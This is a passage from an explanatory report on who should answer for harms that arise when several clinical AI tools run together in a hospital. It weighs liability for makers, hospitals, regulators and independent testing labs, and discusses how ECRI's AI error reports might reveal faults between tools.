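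In November, the association called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and wants hospitals, insurers or vendors held responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

That last proposal could matter for combinations, because a ward nurse or doctor usually can't opt out of the hospital's alerts. But it refers to specific products and harmful errors. In the example of the dismissed sepsis alert, the hospital required both tools, and the harm came from their combined burden. A law that assigned responsibility product by product could still leave nobody clearly responsible for the pair.

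### Four ways to assign responsibility

**Makers answer for their products, and clinicians for how they use them.** This rule is closest to current practice. Makers know their own products best, and a clinician can take account of the particular patient, as a doctor does when prescribing several drugs. The rule is cheap and needs no new institution. However, patients can be harmed by effects that neither party can see, such as the delay to a scan that a triage tool didn't flag. Makers could reduce the problem by disclosing what their tools share with others, such as inputs and the staff they interrupt, and how many alerts to expect.

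Hospitals must assure the combination as a whole, because only they know which tools they run, how many nurses are on duty and who reads the scans. They can also change the combination the same day by switching a tool off. IEC 80001-1 already takes this approach to networks.

The drawback is that validation takes a lot of work. In 2024, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no US health system that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. Sanford Health, which had 48 medical centres, used a governance committee and a data team to vet new AI. One of its executives said the process took a great deal of resources and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems. Both were talking about validating single tools.

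Small hospitals would bear a disproportionate share of the work, because the amount depends more on the number of tools than on the number of patients. Suppose every tool links directly to four others, makers update each tool twice a year, and rechecking one link takes two days of staff time.

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Beds | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tools | 15 | 50 |
| Days of rechecking a year | 240 | 800 |
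| Days per bed | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The small hospital would need more than one full-time analyst, and its cost per bed would be three times as high. It might reasonably respond by using fewer tools, and so go without some that would have helped its patients.

**Regulators should approve combinations.** A regulator can demand data that a vendor would refuse to give a hospital, and can require evidence before a combination is used on patients. One assessment could also serve hundreds of hospitals that run the same pair of models. But approving each hospital's combination separately would be too slow to be practical, and each update could make the approval out of date. Gerke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about approving tools for individual hospitals.

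A narrower rule is more realistic. Regulators could require evidence of how products work together when companies sell or recommend them together, and ask makers of triage tools to report the delay for patients whose scans the tool doesn't flag. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and avoid burdensome monitoring that isn't based on a product's risk.

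**Independent laboratories should test combinations.** A laboratory could spread the cost of one test over many hospitals, which would help small ones most. It could also run two companies' products on the same records without revealing either company's secrets to the other. In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, was planning a network of "assurance labs" with no commercial ties to the vendors whose models they tested, according to Axios. The Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care* reports that the AMA has also called for third parties to validate whether AI tools are explainable.

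But a laboratory doesn't have the hospital's nurses, queues or habits, so it couldn't measure how a particular night shift responds to two alerts. Califf said that single models also need validation in the situation where people use them. If vendors pay the laboratory, it may be reluctant to publish bad results, and if hospitals pay, the smallest may again go without testing.

The groups involved mostly want someone else to be responsible. Physicians say it should be makers and hospitals. Provider groups have told the FDA that makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is good for a single tool's accuracy but poor for combinations, because the maker doesn't know what else the hospital runs.

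The hospital is the best candidate for overall responsibility because it chooses the combination, but that doesn't mean each hospital should do all the testing. A small hospital could list its tools and how they are linked, use a laboratory's results for common pairs of tools, and do only the local checks itself. This would work only if makers had to disclose what their tools share and when the tools change.

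### Whether a report on one product can reveal a fault between two

Hospitals can also learn from failures. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, has collected reports of device problems since 1972. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI extended its network to AI in August 2026. Staff can report a suspected AI error confidentially and free of charge, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue a public or industry warning if they identify a hazard.

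ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, but the share who were unsure suggests that reports may miss errors. A harmful interaction between two correct outputs will be even harder for people to recognize than a single wrong output.

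Some interactions are easier to report than others. A doctor who gets contradictory advice about fluids can name both tools. But a nurse who missed a sepsis alert might report only the sepsis tool, and an investigator who tested that tool would find it working normally. If a triage device delays another patient's scan, staff may report a slow radiology department and never mention AI. Damage to the data used for retraining might go unreported because it has no obvious moment of failure.

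Pooling many reports could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single one. Suppose ECRI receives 40 reports of missed sepsis alerts, 30 of them from hospitals that also run the same deterioration tool. If half of all hospitals with the sepsis alert run that tool, and the two groups are otherwise similar, missed alerts are three times as common where both are in use. That would justify an investigation. If three-quarters of the hospitals run it, 30 of the 40 reports would be expected to come from them by chance.

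This comparison requires each report to list the other tools in use, and ECRI would also need to know how many hospitals have each combination. Drug-safety reports have long listed a patient's other medicines for the same reason. The FDA's form for device problems has a space for other medical products in use, but whoever fills it in may not know which models were running in the background. A hospital that kept an exposure log of its AI tools, much like the data logger in the integrated clinical environment, could attach the log entries for the relevant hours to a report on any one of them.
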